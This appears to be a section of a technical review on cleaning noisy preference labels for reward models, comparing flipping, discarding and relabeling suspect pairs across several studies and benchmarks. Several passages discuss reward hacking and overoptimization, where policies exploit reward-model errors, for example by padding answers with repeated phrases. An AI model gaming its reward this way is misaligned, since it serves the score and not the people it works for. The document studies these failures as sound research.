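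The developer may also consistently overestimate q, which favors discarding. Uncertainty about q alone does not, because the expected signal from flipping depends only on the average of q's plausible values. With 40% of labels deliberately flipped, Collaborative Reward Modeling's loss ranking identified the mislabeled pairs with 83% precision. At that precision, flipping a suspect pair contributes an expected signal of +0.66. If precision on real crowd labels is 47%, each flip contributes −0.06 instead.

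When both responses in a pair are bad, flipping the label makes the other bad response the chosen one. A reward model can still learn something from that comparison, but a policy trained directly on the chosen responses learns to produce bad text whichever label is used.

Systematic errors in the detector are worse, because flipping adds them to the data as new labels. In the earlier example of a reward model that has learned only to prefer longer responses, discarding the 30 correct labels it flags raises the best-fitting margin from 0.41 to 1.79, while flipping them raises it to 2.20. Flipping contested pairs carries a similar risk, because it records a preference that the annotator did not hold.

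### Evidence that flipping helps

Wang and colleagues found that flipping helped models trained only on the lowest-margin pairs. Their full training runs are better evidence of whether flipping helps a whole dataset. In those runs, they compared ordinary training with three denoising variants on three validation sets: one with the original labels, one with GPT-4's labels, and one with only the pairs on which the two agreed.

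Which training method does best depends on whose labels count as correct. Ordinary training did best on the original validation labels. On the other two sets, its accuracy fluctuated considerably, while the denoised models were steady and did better overall. Wang and colleagues conclude that the ordinary model overfitted to noise. That is plausible, but the same result would appear if the original labels followed a consistent preference that GPT-4 does not share.

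Flipping also made the reward model confident sooner. With the lowest tenth of labels flipped, its predicted probabilities clustered near 0 and 1 by about 5,000 steps, compared with 10,000 for the original labels. This may be because the flipped labels reflect what people meant. But ten similar reward models determined which labels were flipped, so another such model would fit the new labels easily whether or not they were right.

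In GPT-4 evaluations, policies trained against the denoised reward models gave clearly better answers to harmful prompts than a policy trained against the ordinary reward model. The improvement in helpfulness was smaller. A reward model trained with an adjusted loss but no flipped or softened labels led to a similar improvement, so the gains can't be attributed to flipping alone.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *RLTHF*. They trained a reward model on the original human labels and flipped every pair to which it gave a negative margin, which was 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of OpenAI's summary comparisons. They then used DPO to train 3-billion-parameter policies on either the original labels or the flipped ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each policy's responses with the starting model's on 4,000 test prompts.

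| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Flipped where the margin was negative | 55.7% | 60.2% |

With 4,000 prompts, each win rate is uncertain by about 1.5 points. The 4.7-point gain on HH-RLHF is therefore hard to attribute to the choice of prompts, but the 0.8-point gain on summaries could be due to it. Xu and colleagues infer that flipping corrected more labels than it made wrong. They did not train a policy with the same pairs discarded, so the experiment does not show whether flipping works better than discarding.

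### Thirteen methods on four datasets

Yeh and Li compared the two treatments in PrefCleanBench, a benchmark that applies 13 cleaning methods to four datasets. For each cleaned dataset, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to reproduce the chosen responses and then trained it on the pairs with DPO. The gold reward came from an 8-billion-parameter reward model that was not used in the cleaning.

Ten of the methods come from five detectors, each used once to remove pairs and once to flip them. The detectors are a GPT-4o judge, the mean margin of eight models trained on the dataset, a majority vote of six public reward models, a unanimous vote of the same six, and a "difficulty gap". Difficulty is the perplexity of a response given its prompt, divided by its perplexity without the prompt. A high ratio means that the prompt does little to make the response more predictable. The gap method flags the pairs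 in which the chosen response's ratio is lowest relative to the rejected one's.

The other three methods do not compare the two responses. One removes pairs based only on the difficulty of the chosen response. The other two use a tagging model that lists the topics and intentions in each prompt. One keeps the 6,000 prompts with the most tags, and the other keeps 6,000 prompts that cover the most varied tags.

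| Method | Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | – | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o judge | Remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o judge | Flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Mean margin | Remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Mean margin | Flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote | Remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
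| Unanimous vote | Flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Majority vote | Remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote | Flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Difficulty gap | Remove | 5.82 | 3.99 | 7.11 | 6.75 |
| Difficulty gap | Flip | 5.33 | 4.07 | 5.23 | 5.50 |
| Difficulty of chosen response | Remove | 3.97 | 3.84 | 6.24 | 5.83 |
| Complex prompts | Keep 6,000 | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
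| Diverse prompts | Keep 6,000 | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |

Removing the flagged pairs gave a higher gold reward than flipping them in 16 of 20 comparisons. Removal beat the uncleaned data in 13 of the 20, and flipping did so in 3. Removal by majority vote gave the highest gold reward on every dataset.

To see why flipping did badly, Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged and 50 that it had not. The unflagged pairs tended to have a clear instruction or a specific question. Many flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions with no product data. The responses to these prompts were generic or made up, so neither the original label nor the flipped one was very useful. Some flagged labels were correct, and flipping made them wrong.

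Yeh and Li also compared the judge with the committee on HH-RLHF by reading 50 pairs that only the judge had flagged and 50 that only the committee had. The two mostly differed on pairs whose responses were similar in quality, including pairs in which both responses were harmful. Yeh and Li suggest that the committee is more likely than a single judge to remove such pairs because they get mixed votes. The arithmetic does not support this explanation, because if six models vote at random and independently, at least four vote against the label only 34% of the time, whereas a single judge that has to pick a winner would reject half of such labels.

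### How well the conclusions hold up

Label quality does not easily explain the PKU-SafeRLHF column. Removing only the pairs that all six models reject cut the gold reward from 6.32 to 3.27, but removing every pair that a majority rejects, which includes those same pairs, raised it to 8.48. Two other reward models ranked the three policies in the same order, so the drop is not specific to one reward model. The three lowest scores in the column are almost identical (3.27, 3.20 and 3.18). Perhaps training on this dataset settles into one of two behaviors, such as refusing harmful requests or answering them, and small changes in the data determine which. Repeated runs would be needed to distinguish this from chance.

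Yeh and Li's second measure overstates the benefit of cleaning because it counts ties in cleaning's favor. It is the share of 200 test prompts on which GPT-4o rated the cleaned policy's response at least as good as the uncleaned policy's. If two policies are equally good and 30% of the comparisons are ties, the share is 65% rather than 50%. On UltraFeedback, all 13 methods scored between 58% and 69%, but only three raised the gold reward.

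The advantage of majority-vote removal looks more robust. Yeh and Li tested removal with seven other training algorithms, and it raised the gold reward in 26 of 28 cases. With four other base models, it raised the reward in 11 of 16 cases, including all eight on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF but only three of the eight on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. One of the two alternative reward models also scored the policy trained on uncleaned UltraFeedback higher than all 13 policies trained on cleaned versions.

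It is less clear that the improvement comes from removing wrong labels. Choosing complex prompts without looking at the labels beat the uncleaned data in 22 of the 28 tests with other algorithms, compared with 26 for the committee. Its share of wins and ties, as judged by GPT-4o, was higher than the committee's on HH-RLHF (76% against 71%) and slightly higher on PKU-SafeRLHF. It did worse with other base models, winning 7 of 16 tests. Since the flagged HelpSteer2 pairs had poor prompts, the committee may help partly by selecting pairs with good prompts.

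Removal also shortens training. At the benchmark's batch size of 64, one pass over HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs takes about 2,500 updates, while one pass over 6,000 retained prompts takes 94. A policy that trains less stays closer to its starting point, which could change its gold reward regardless of label quality. Removing the same number of pairs at random would control for this, but neither the main results nor the appendices include that comparison.

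PrefCleanBench also puts flipping at a disadvantage because Yeh and Li fine-tune on the chosen responses before DPO, so every wrong flip also gives the policy a worse response to imitate. Xu and colleagues, who found a benefit from flipping by margin on the same dataset, compared both of their policies with one shared starting model. This may partly explain the different results, along with different base models and measures of success. Reward models aren't trained to imitate the chosen responses, so PrefCleanBench probably overstates how much flipping would hurt them.

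### How many pairs to remove

Yeh and Li tried removing 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the pairs by mean margin and by difficulty gap. The table gives the gold reward for removal by mean margin.

| Dataset | No cleaning | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | Average of the four rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 6.14 | 5.93 | 6.33 | 6.06 | 6.12 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 3.99 | 3.89 | 3.84 | 3.73 | 3.86 |
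| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 6.00 | 6.48 | 5.88 | 5.87 | 6.06 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 5.66 | 6.53 | 6.40 | 6.54 | 6.28 |

They conclude that removing 20 to 30% of pairs works best, which is close to the share of noisy labels that earlier work had estimated for HH-RLHF. The table supports this only weakly. On HelpSteer2, removing the 10% most suspect pairs lowers the gold reward by 0.85, but removing 20% restores it completely. It is odd that removing the next 10% would undo the harm, so differences of several tenths may just be noise.

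A developer has to pick a removal rate before seeing the results, but Yeh and Li did not do this for their main comparison. Averaged over the four rates, removal by margin beat the uncleaned data only on HH-RLHF, and only by 0.12. On UltraFeedback, every rate made the policy worse. GPT-4 produced UltraFeedback's labels, so a low margin there may more often indicate a hard comparison than a careless annotator.

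Precision near the cutoff is a better basis for setting the rate than precision across the whole flagged set. On Wang and colleagues' validation pairs, GPT-4 disagreed with 84% of the labels in the lowest 3% and about 46% of those near a margin of zero, which is roughly a quarter of the way up the ranking. If precision falls steadily in between, it drops below two thirds at about the 12th percentile. By the rough rule above, a developer who trusts GPT-4 would flip the lowest 12% or so and discard or relabel pairs beyond that point. Treating all pairs below zero the same way would be wrong for about half of them.

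### Two thresholds

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) trains simulated robots from comparisons between short clips of movement. At every update of the reward model, it uses two loss thresholds to keep pairs with a low loss, flip pairs with a very high loss, and drop those in between.

The lower threshold comes from a short argument. Suppose every correctly labeled pair has a loss of at most ρ. The reward model then gives each correct label a probability of at least exp(−ρ), so it gives the reversed label at most 1 − exp(−ρ). The loss on a flipped label is therefore at least

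−log(1 − exp(−ρ)) ≈ −log ρ + ρ/2.

If ρ is 0.3, a flipped label has a loss of at least 1.35, so pairs with a lower loss are safe to keep. RIME estimates ρ from the pairs it classified as correctly labeled in the previous update. It also adds a tolerance proportional to the spread of the losses, because a robot that is still learning keeps producing unfamiliar movements that raise the loss on correct labels too. RIME reduces this tolerance over time.

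RIME fixes the upper threshold at 3 log 10, or about 6.9, so it flips a label only if the reward model gives that label a probability below 1 in 1,000. This corresponds to a margin below about −6.9. In Wang and colleagues' example about studying for a test, the margin was −5.86, so RIME would drop that pair instead of flipping it. Scores from different reward models are not on the same scale, but the comparison gives an idea of how strict the rule is.

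Cheng and colleagues tested the two thresholds separately with 30% of labels flipped at random. The table gives five-run averages for a walking robot, scored by total reward, and for a robot arm pressing a button.

| Treatment | Walking | Button pressed |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 483 | 26% |
| Flip only | 492 | 35% |
| Drop only | 693 | 51% |
| Drop and flip | 741 | 80% |

Dropping doubtful pairs accounts for most of the improvement on the walking task. Flipping adds little without dropping, probably because a reward model trained on every wrong label rarely makes predictions confident enough to trigger a flip. With dropping in place, flipping the extreme pairs seems to help further, especially on the button task. But the standard deviations are large, from 139 to 188 for the walking task and from 16 to 30 points for the button task.

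RIME also did well with real annotators. Five students with no background in robotics gave 100 labels for a robot learning backflips. Nearly 40% of their labels disagreed with an expert's reward function, but the robot still learned to do several flips in a row.

This carries over to language models only to a limited extent. The argument for the lower threshold holds only if ρ is below 0.69, meaning that the reward model gives every correct label a probability above one half. Otherwise, the losses of correct and flipped labels overlap. But reward models misrank about 30% of unseen HH-RLHF pairs, and many of those labels are surely correct.

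The errors in most of these tests were also random. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) retested RIME with errors that depend on what is in the clips. In some versions, the simulated annotator makes more errors when the two clips are similar. In others, the errors depend on how hard the robot's joints push, or fall on the pairs the reward model is least certain about. RIME did much worse in some of these settings than with random flips, and methods with no noise handling beat it in most of them.

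Errors on uncertain pairs show how this can happen. When the margin is near zero, the loss is about 0.69 whether the label is right or wrong, so a wrong label stays below the loss threshold and the method keeps it. Structured errors can also be easier to handle than random ones. Li and colleagues found this for errors tied to joint force in the walking robot, and the difference grew with the error rate.

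### Soft labels and flip probabilities

Thresholds treat two nearly identical pairs differently if they fall on either side of the line. One alternative is label smoothing, which Wang and colleagues applied to pairs with negative mean margins. It replaces the usual loss with

loss = −(1 − α) log σ(m) − α log σ(−m).

With label smoothing, the loss is lowest at a margin of log((1 − α)/α), which is 1.39 for α = 0.2 and zero for α = 0.5. On the lowest tenth of pairs, smoothing and flipping both reduced the harm from wrong labels. On pairs between the 30th and 40th percentiles, smoothing had almost no effect. Smoothing teaches the reward model that two responses are close in quality, which suits a near tie but not a clear pair with the wrong label.

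FA-DPO, a method from Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, treats a doubtful label as possibly wrong instead. It gives each pair its own flip probability ε and minimizes

loss = −log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)],

where p is the probability that the policy gives the recorded label. The expression in brackets is the formula for random flips, but with a different ε for every pair. The resulting gradient weight is the usual one, 1 − p, multiplied by (1 − 2ε)p / [(1 − 2ε)p + ε].

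| Flip probability | Weight at margin −3 | Weight at margin 0 | Weight at margin +3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −0.04 | −0.30 | −0.12 |

The table includes keeping, discarding and flipping a pair. At ε = 0 the pair trains as usual, at 0.5 it has no effect, and above 0.5 its gradient reverses. Smaller values of ε mostly affect pairs that the model ranks against their labels. At a margin of −3, raising ε from 0 to 0.2 cuts the weight from 0.95 to 0.12, so a mislabeled pair no longer dominates the gradient late in training.

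The difficulty is estimating ε. Xu and colleagues use logistic regression on six features of each pair, which are the average and absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, log-probabilities and scores under the policy. Training alternates between updating this regression and updating the policy. Swapping the two responses leaves all six features unchanged, so the regression can learn that annotators make more mistakes on long responses, but not that they favor the longer response, because whether that bias causes an error depends on which response is actually better.

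The table gives accuracy on clean test pairs for a 1-billion-parameter policy. The fixed-rate correction comes from Chowdhury and colleagues. HH_Golden is an unusually easy variant of HH-RLHF.

| Dataset | Training | No labels flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | DPO | 68.2 | 58.6 | 51.9 |
| UltraFeedback | Fixed-rate correction | 70.1 | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| UltraFeedback | FA-DPO | 73.1 | 69.8 | 70.8 |
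| HH_Golden | DPO | 98.9 | 83.5 | 58.6 |
| HH_Golden | Fixed-rate correction | 96.8 | 87.8 | 56.8 |
| HH_Golden | FA-DPO | 99.6 | 98.1 | 98.8 |

FA-DPO does about as well with 40% of labels flipped as with 20%, probably because the flips were so regular. Xu and colleagues generated them with a logistic model of the same form as FA-DPO's, using the same kinds of features, and flipped every pair whose flip probability was above 0.8. Two pairs with the same features were therefore either both flipped or both left unchanged. Once the regression has found this pattern, it can undo most of the damage. They made the task harder by giving the regression only the length features, but human errors are unlikely to be anywhere near this regular. They had also removed UltraFeedback pairs with small score gaps before flipping any labels, so the test contained few near ties.

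Without planted flips, a setting closer to ordinary use, FA-DPO was almost 5 points more accurate than plain DPO on UltraFeedback but had the same win rate against the starting model, about 67%.

### Relabeling

A fresh label that is right with probability a has an expected signal of 2a − 1. The best automatic choice between keeping and flipping already gives |1 − 2q|, so relabeling adds

2a − 1 − |1 − 2q|.

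With a = 0.9, this is 0.8 at q = 0.5 and zero at q = 0.1 or q = 0.9. New labels are therefore worth the most where the detector is least certain, and paying people to confirm the most obvious errors wastes money. The new label also has to be more reliable than the old one. A crowd worker who is right 70% of the time adds at most 0.4, and when people disagree about a pair, another label only adds one more opinion.

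Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues prepared their flipped datasets for RLTHF, a method that uses human labels roughly as follows. A language model labels all the pairs, and a reward model trained on those labels ranks them by margin. The method automatically flips the pairs with the most negative margins and sends the pairs ranked just above them to people. The threshold for flipping is the negative of the margin at which the values start to level off near the top of the ranking. If they level off at +4, for example, the method flips every pair below −4.

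The next reward model trains on the human-labeled pairs, each repeated four times, and on the high-margin pairs. Many of the doubtful pairs in between are left out. Xu and colleagues tested this procedure over five rounds on a quarter of HH-RLHF, starting from GPT-4o mini's labels. The human labels amounted to about 5% of the full dataset.

| Version | Accuracy at the start | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
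| No human labels | 75.0% | 75.7% |
| Human labels, no repetition, doubtful pairs kept | 75.0% | 75.8% |
| Full method | 75.0% | 87.7% |

Automatic selection had almost no effect without new information. The new labels also made almost no difference while the doubtful pairs outnumbered them, so combining discarding with relabeling works better here than relabeling alone.

These accuracies are probably optimistic because the experiment collected no new human labels. The "human" labels were the dataset's own, after a reward model had flipped a quarter of them, and the same labels were also used to measure accuracy. Labels that already agree with one reward model are easier for another to predict than fresh human judgments would be. The policies are a better test, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged them without using those labels. On HH-RLHF, the policy trained on RLTHF's labels beat the starting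 model 58.1% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a policy trained with "human" labels on the same number of randomly chosen pairs and 49.2% for one trained on GPT-4o's labels alone.

Language models can also relabel pairs, as they did for most of Skywork-Reward-V2, but then a depends on whether the model judges by the standard the labels should meet.

### Choosing by estimated precision

Before choosing whether to flip, discard or relabel flagged pairs, a developer can estimate what share of them are mislabeled. The developer divides the pairs into a few bands by how suspect they look and draws about 100 from each. Reviewers see the two responses in random order, without the recorded label, and can answer "tie" or "both bad". For each band, the developer then subtracts the share of right labels from the share of wrong ones. The cutoffs below come from the rough rule for a dataset in which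 about 15% of the other labels are wrong.

| Wrong labels minus right labels | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Above +35 points | Flip |
| Between −35 and +35 points | Relabel if the budget allows, otherwise discard |
| Below −35 points | Keep |

With 100 pairs, the difference is uncertain by up to about 20 points either way, so a band near a cutoff needs a larger sample or the more cautious treatment. The difference is +9 for Min and colleagues' pairs flagged for length, which calls for relabeling or discarding them. It is about +67 for Wang and colleagues' lowest group if GPT-4 is right, which favors flipping. Pairs that reviewers call "both bad" are best discarded if the chosen responses will also serve as examples for a policy.

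Before flipping a band, the developer should also calculate the difference separately for flips that would favor the longer response and flips that would favor the shorter one, and do the same for any other bias the detector might have. A band that averages +40 may combine +70 in one direction with +10 in the other. Flipping only the pairs in the +70 direction, and relabeling or discarding the rest, avoids adding the detector's bias to the labels.

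## Effect of cleaning on overoptimization

Cleaning can correct most of the wrong labels in a dataset and still leave the policy no better, because the policy can also exploit errors in the reward model's scores for responses unlike any in the dataset. Testing whether cleaning helps requires optimizing a policy against the reward model and tracking the gold reward as optimization proceeds. Papers on cleaning rarely report this full test. PrefCleanBench, for instance, reports gold rewards for policies trained with DPO, and gives one average per dataset rather than a curve.

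### What a direct test would measure

A direct test would be to train one reward model on the original pairs and another on the cleaned pairs, optimize a policy against each, and record the gold reward at many values of the KL divergence. The main quantities to compare are the highest gold reward each policy reaches, the KL divergence at which it gets there, and the gap between the reward model's score and the gold reward at equal KL divergence.

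Measuring the effect of cleaning at only one level of optimization can give the wrong answer. The table applies Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-n, R(d) = d(α − βd), to invented values of α and β for uncleaned data and two filters.

| Data | α | β | Gold reward at KL 1 | Gold reward at KL 9 | Peak gold reward | KL at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncleaned | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.25 | 6.3 |
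| Filter A | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 9.0 |
| Filter B | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 4.0 |

Filter B makes overoptimization worse. The gold reward peaks earlier and lower with it than with no cleaning, even though both filters look like improvements at a KL divergence of 1.

Each reward model's scores have their own range, so measuring the gap between score and gold reward requires a common scale. Aouad and colleagues express both as gains over the starting model's average and divide each gain by a standard deviation.

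The test also needs a control that removes the same number of pairs at random. In a large dataset, having less data should itself matter little, but removing pairs also shortens training.

Testing whether cleaning reduces overoptimization requires more than one reward model per condition. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same correctly labeled data with different random seeds. Under best-of-n, some of the five overoptimized and one did not. A cleaning method tested with a single seed could therefore appear to succeed or fail by chance.

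Best-of-n makes the test fairly cheap. Generating 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and scoring them took Coste and colleagues about 700 GPU hours, but an experimenter can reuse such a pool for every new reward model. Suppose the pool for a prompt has N responses, sorted from the lowest score to the highest. If we draw n of them at random, the response in position i wins with probability

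C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging the gold rewards with these weights gives the whole curve, for every n up to N, from one round of scoring.

Reinforcement learning needs a separate training run for each reward model, and its KL divergences cannot be compared with those from best-of-n. Coste and colleagues also trained policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. Most of those runs stayed below an estimated KL divergence of 150, whereas best-of-12,500 has a KL divergence of 8.4. A comparison of cleaned and uncleaned data should therefore use the same optimization method for both.

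### How much perfect cleaning could help

When experimenters flip labels themselves, training on the unflipped version shows what a perfect cleaner would achieve.

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences as their gold reward. They labeled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts with it, then trained 44-million-parameter reward models on either the correct labels or a version with 25% of the labels flipped. With correct labels, overoptimization was hard to observe in the range of n they could feasibly test, so they used the flipped labels when they wanted to show it clearly.

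Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, repeated this comparison with 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 and 80,000 pairs, using four seeds for each condition. In some runs the gold reward peaked and then fell even though every label was correct. The fall was more pronounced with 25% of the labels flipped, and more apparent with fewer pairs. Perfect cleaning would therefore remove only part of the overoptimization, and discarding the mislabeled pairs would slightly offset the benefit by shrinking the dataset.

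In some runs, the gold reward fell as soon as n rose above one, instead of first rising to a peak. In some of the runs with flipped labels, it fell or stayed flat over a wide range of n and then rose suddenly. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the expected gold reward under best-of-n either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once, at either a peak or a low point. An experimenter who stops at a moderate n could therefore mistake a temporary dip for a collapse.

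Both experiments trained each reward model for five passes over the data. Wrong labels do more harm when the model trains long enough to memorize them, so flips probably have a smaller effect in ordinary practice, where one pass is usual. The reward models were also tiny by current standards. On the other hand, random flips are the mildest kind of label error, and the labels came from the gold model itself, so neither experiment shows what a developer would gain by correcting a systematic error.

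Zhang and colleagues ran a similar comparison with PPO. They trained one 3-billion-parameter reward model without added flips and another with 30% of the labels flipped, then scored the policies' responses with a separate 6.9-billion-parameter gold reward model. The gold score kept improving with the clean reward model but declined late in training with the noisy one. On helpfulness prompts, the policy trained against the clean reward model had a win rate of 74.3%, compared with 48.7% for the policy trained against the noisy one.

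This is close to the direct test, but the plots show gold score and KL divergence separately over training. The policy trained against the noisy reward model also moved further from its starting point, which may explain some of its decline. At equal KL divergence, the two policies' gold scores might be closer than they are at the end of training.

Flipped labels did much less harm to policies trained with DPO than to those trained with PPO. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels, the DPO policy's win rate, counting each tie as half a win, fell from 86.0% to 83.5% on helpfulness prompts and from 71.0% to 69.5% on harmlessness prompts. Restoring every flipped label would therefore gain only 2.5 and 1.5 points. The PPO and DPO experiments used different flip rates, so their results are not directly comparable. A larger effect under PPO is still plausible because PPO keeps generating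 new responses and can learn to produce ones that a damaged reward model overrates, while DPO trains on a fixed set.

#### Noise that falls on near ties

In Aouad and colleagues' noise test, the √(log M) trend held when noise changed a third of the labels, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because most of the changed labels were on near ties. The researchers drew each label from the Bradley–Terry model, using the difference in gold reward, rather than flipping labels at a uniform rate. A pair with a difference of 0.2 therefore had a 45% chance of the "wrong" label, and a pair with a difference of 3 had a 5% chance. Labels drawn this way fit the assumptions of a Bradley–Terry reward model, which can still recover the right margins with enough pairs.

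The test also checked the shape of the trend, not its height, because Aouad and colleagues fitted a separate intercept and slope for each condition. A noisy curve that rose half as steeply could fit just as well. The fit was somewhat looser with noise. For the smallest reward model, which had 600 million parameters, R² (the share of the variation the curve explains) fell from 0.992 to 0.951 under best-of-n. Aouad and colleagues suggest that noisy labels need more comparisons before the trend appears cleanly.

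Their theoretical results are consistent with this. The upper limit on the achievable gain is the same for noisy and noiseless labels, but the guaranteed gain depends on the amount of noise. If most of the suspect labels in a dataset are on near ties, collecting more pairs may help as much as cleaning. The result provides little evidence about confident errors on clear pairs.

### Policies trained against cleaned reward models

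The studies above compare data with known label flips to data with none. Wang and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and the SelectiveRM paper also trained policies against reward models, but built those models from data cleaned or filtered without prior knowledge of which labels were wrong. None of these policy comparisons plots gold reward against KL divergence.

#### KL divergence during PPO

Wang and colleagues ran PPO without the usual penalty on KL divergence to expose differences between reward models. With the ordinary reward model, KL divergence rose sharply and erratically late in training, and the perplexity of the policy's output fluctuated. With the three denoised reward models (two trained on flipped labels and one on softened labels), KL divergence rose steadily and roughly linearly.

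A sudden rise in KL divergence is a reasonable warning sign because it often means that the policy has found something the reward model scores too highly. But a policy can also move far from its starting point and still improve. With Wang and colleagues' adjusted loss and unchanged labels, KL divergence rose as sharply as with the ordinary reward model, yet the policy's answers to harmful prompts improved much as they did with denoised labels.

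#### Reward models trained on half of the data

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on the full HH-RLHF dataset and on its robust (low-loss), non-robust (high-loss) and ambiguous (variable-loss) halves, then trained a policy against each reward model. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with a common set of reference answers. The table gives each policy's share of wins minus its share of losses.

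| Data for the reward model | Helpfulness prompts | Harmlessness prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Robust half | +19.1 | +46.6 |
| Full dataset | +7.0 | +19.6 |
| Non-robust half | −9.7 | +14.0 |
| Ambiguous half | −22.1 | +5.3 |

Training the reward model on half of the data gave a much better policy than training it on all of the data, which is the strongest policy result for filtering by loss. Label errors are a less convincing explanation for the order of the lower rows. Mislabeled pairs should be concentrated in the non-robust half, but the ambiguous half gave worse policies on both kinds of prompt. A reward model trained on the non-robust half still produced a policy that beat the reference answers on harmlessness, so many of that half's labels must have been correct.

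There is no policy for a random half of the data, and the table does not show how far each policy moved. This second gap matters because filtering changes the scale of the scores. When training includes a KL penalty with coefficient c, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

(probability under the starting model) × exp(r / c),

where r is the response's score. Doubling every score therefore has the same effect as halving the penalty. Easy pairs with consistent labels support larger margins, so the robust half probably gave the policy a stronger push at the same setting. Its advantage might shrink if the experimenters tuned c separately for each reward model. The same concern applies to filters that make reward models overconfident on contested pairs.

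Collaborative Reward Modeling also reports policy results, some of them from a version for DPO in which two policies select training pairs for each other. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user prompts, GPT-4 compared one of these policies with a policy trained by ordinary DPO. The collaborative version won 34% of the comparisons and lost 28% with the original labels, won 38% and lost 21% with a fifth of the labels flipped, and won 51% and lost 14% with two fifths flipped. Its advantage is only 6 points with the original labels and grows with the number of flips, as we would expect if the method removes flipped pairs. Because DPO has no separate reward model to optimize against, these comparisons measure the quality of the final policy, not overoptimization in the sense used here.

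#### Safety scores after GRPO

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt, to train two 7-billion-parameter models against reward models built from PKU-SafeRLHF data. The researchers used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to judge how safe the answers were on three benchmarks.

| Policy | Reward model | HarmBench | FFT | DAN |
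|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Standard training | 0.727 | 0.217 | 0.658 |
| Qwen 2.5 | ILDE | 0.740 | 0.255 | 0.671 |
| Qwen 2.5 | SelectiveRM | 0.745 | 0.268 | 0.684 |
| Llama 2 | Standard training | 0.953 | 0.784 | 0.782 |
| Llama 2 | ILDE | 0.958 | 0.808 | 0.786 |
| Llama 2 | SelectiveRM | 0.965 | 0.820 | 0.795 |

SelectiveRM scores highest in all six comparisons. It beats standard training by 1 to 5 points and ILDE, the strongest competing method, by about 1 point. The paper attributes the lower scores of standard training to reward hacking. Final scores cannot establish that, because a reward model that was less informative from the start would also leave the policy with a lower score. Distinguishing the two explanations would require knowing whether safety rose and then fell during training, or at least how safe each policy was before GRPO.

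The scores also don't measure helpfulness. A policy that refused every request would do very well on a test of harmful prompts, and a reward model trained on safety ratings could over-reward refusal in doubtful cases.

### How cleaning can strengthen an error

Suppose 60% of the labels in a group of pairs favor the longer response, and the detector is biased toward length. It drops 5% of the pairs whose labels favor the longer response and 30% of those whose labels favor the shorter one. Of every 100 pairs, 57 of the 60 favoring the longer response remain, along with 28 of the 40 favoring the shorter one. The share favoring the longer response rises from 60% to 67%, and the reward margin that best fits the labels rises from 0.41 to 0.71.

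The filter can do this even when most of the labels it removes are wrong. Suppose 10 of the 100 labels are wrong, 5 in each direction. All 3 of the dropped labels that favor length are wrong, and so are 5 of the 12 that favor brevity. The filter then has a precision of 53% and a recall of 80%, and the error rate falls from 10% to 2.4%. But the longer response is actually better in 60% of the original pairs, and the share of labels that favor it rises from 60% to 67% after cleaning.

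Training a policy magnifies the difference. For example, a starting model might give long and short answers equally often and be trained with a KL penalty of c = 0.5 against a reward model that has learned only this margin. By the formula above, the trained policy would give long answers 69% of the time with the original labels and 81% with the cleaned ones. With a weaker penalty of c = 0.2, the figures are 88% and 97%.

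A policy trained by reinforcement learning can also write answers longer than any in the dataset, which the reward model can score only by extending its general preference for length. In an example from Coste and colleagues, a policy trained against a single reward model is asked for the airport closest to Seattle. It names the right one, then repeatedly says that the airport is a major hub and a popular destination. The experiment had no deliberately added length bias. A filter that strengthened such a bias would further encourage this repetition.

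The pairs that a biased detector drops are often the ones that would have limited overoptimization, such as those in which a short, correct answer beats a long, padded one. If the filter removes 5% of the pairs in which the longer answer wins and 30% of those in which the shorter answer wins, the developer can cap the removal rate for the second group or have its flagged pairs relabeled.

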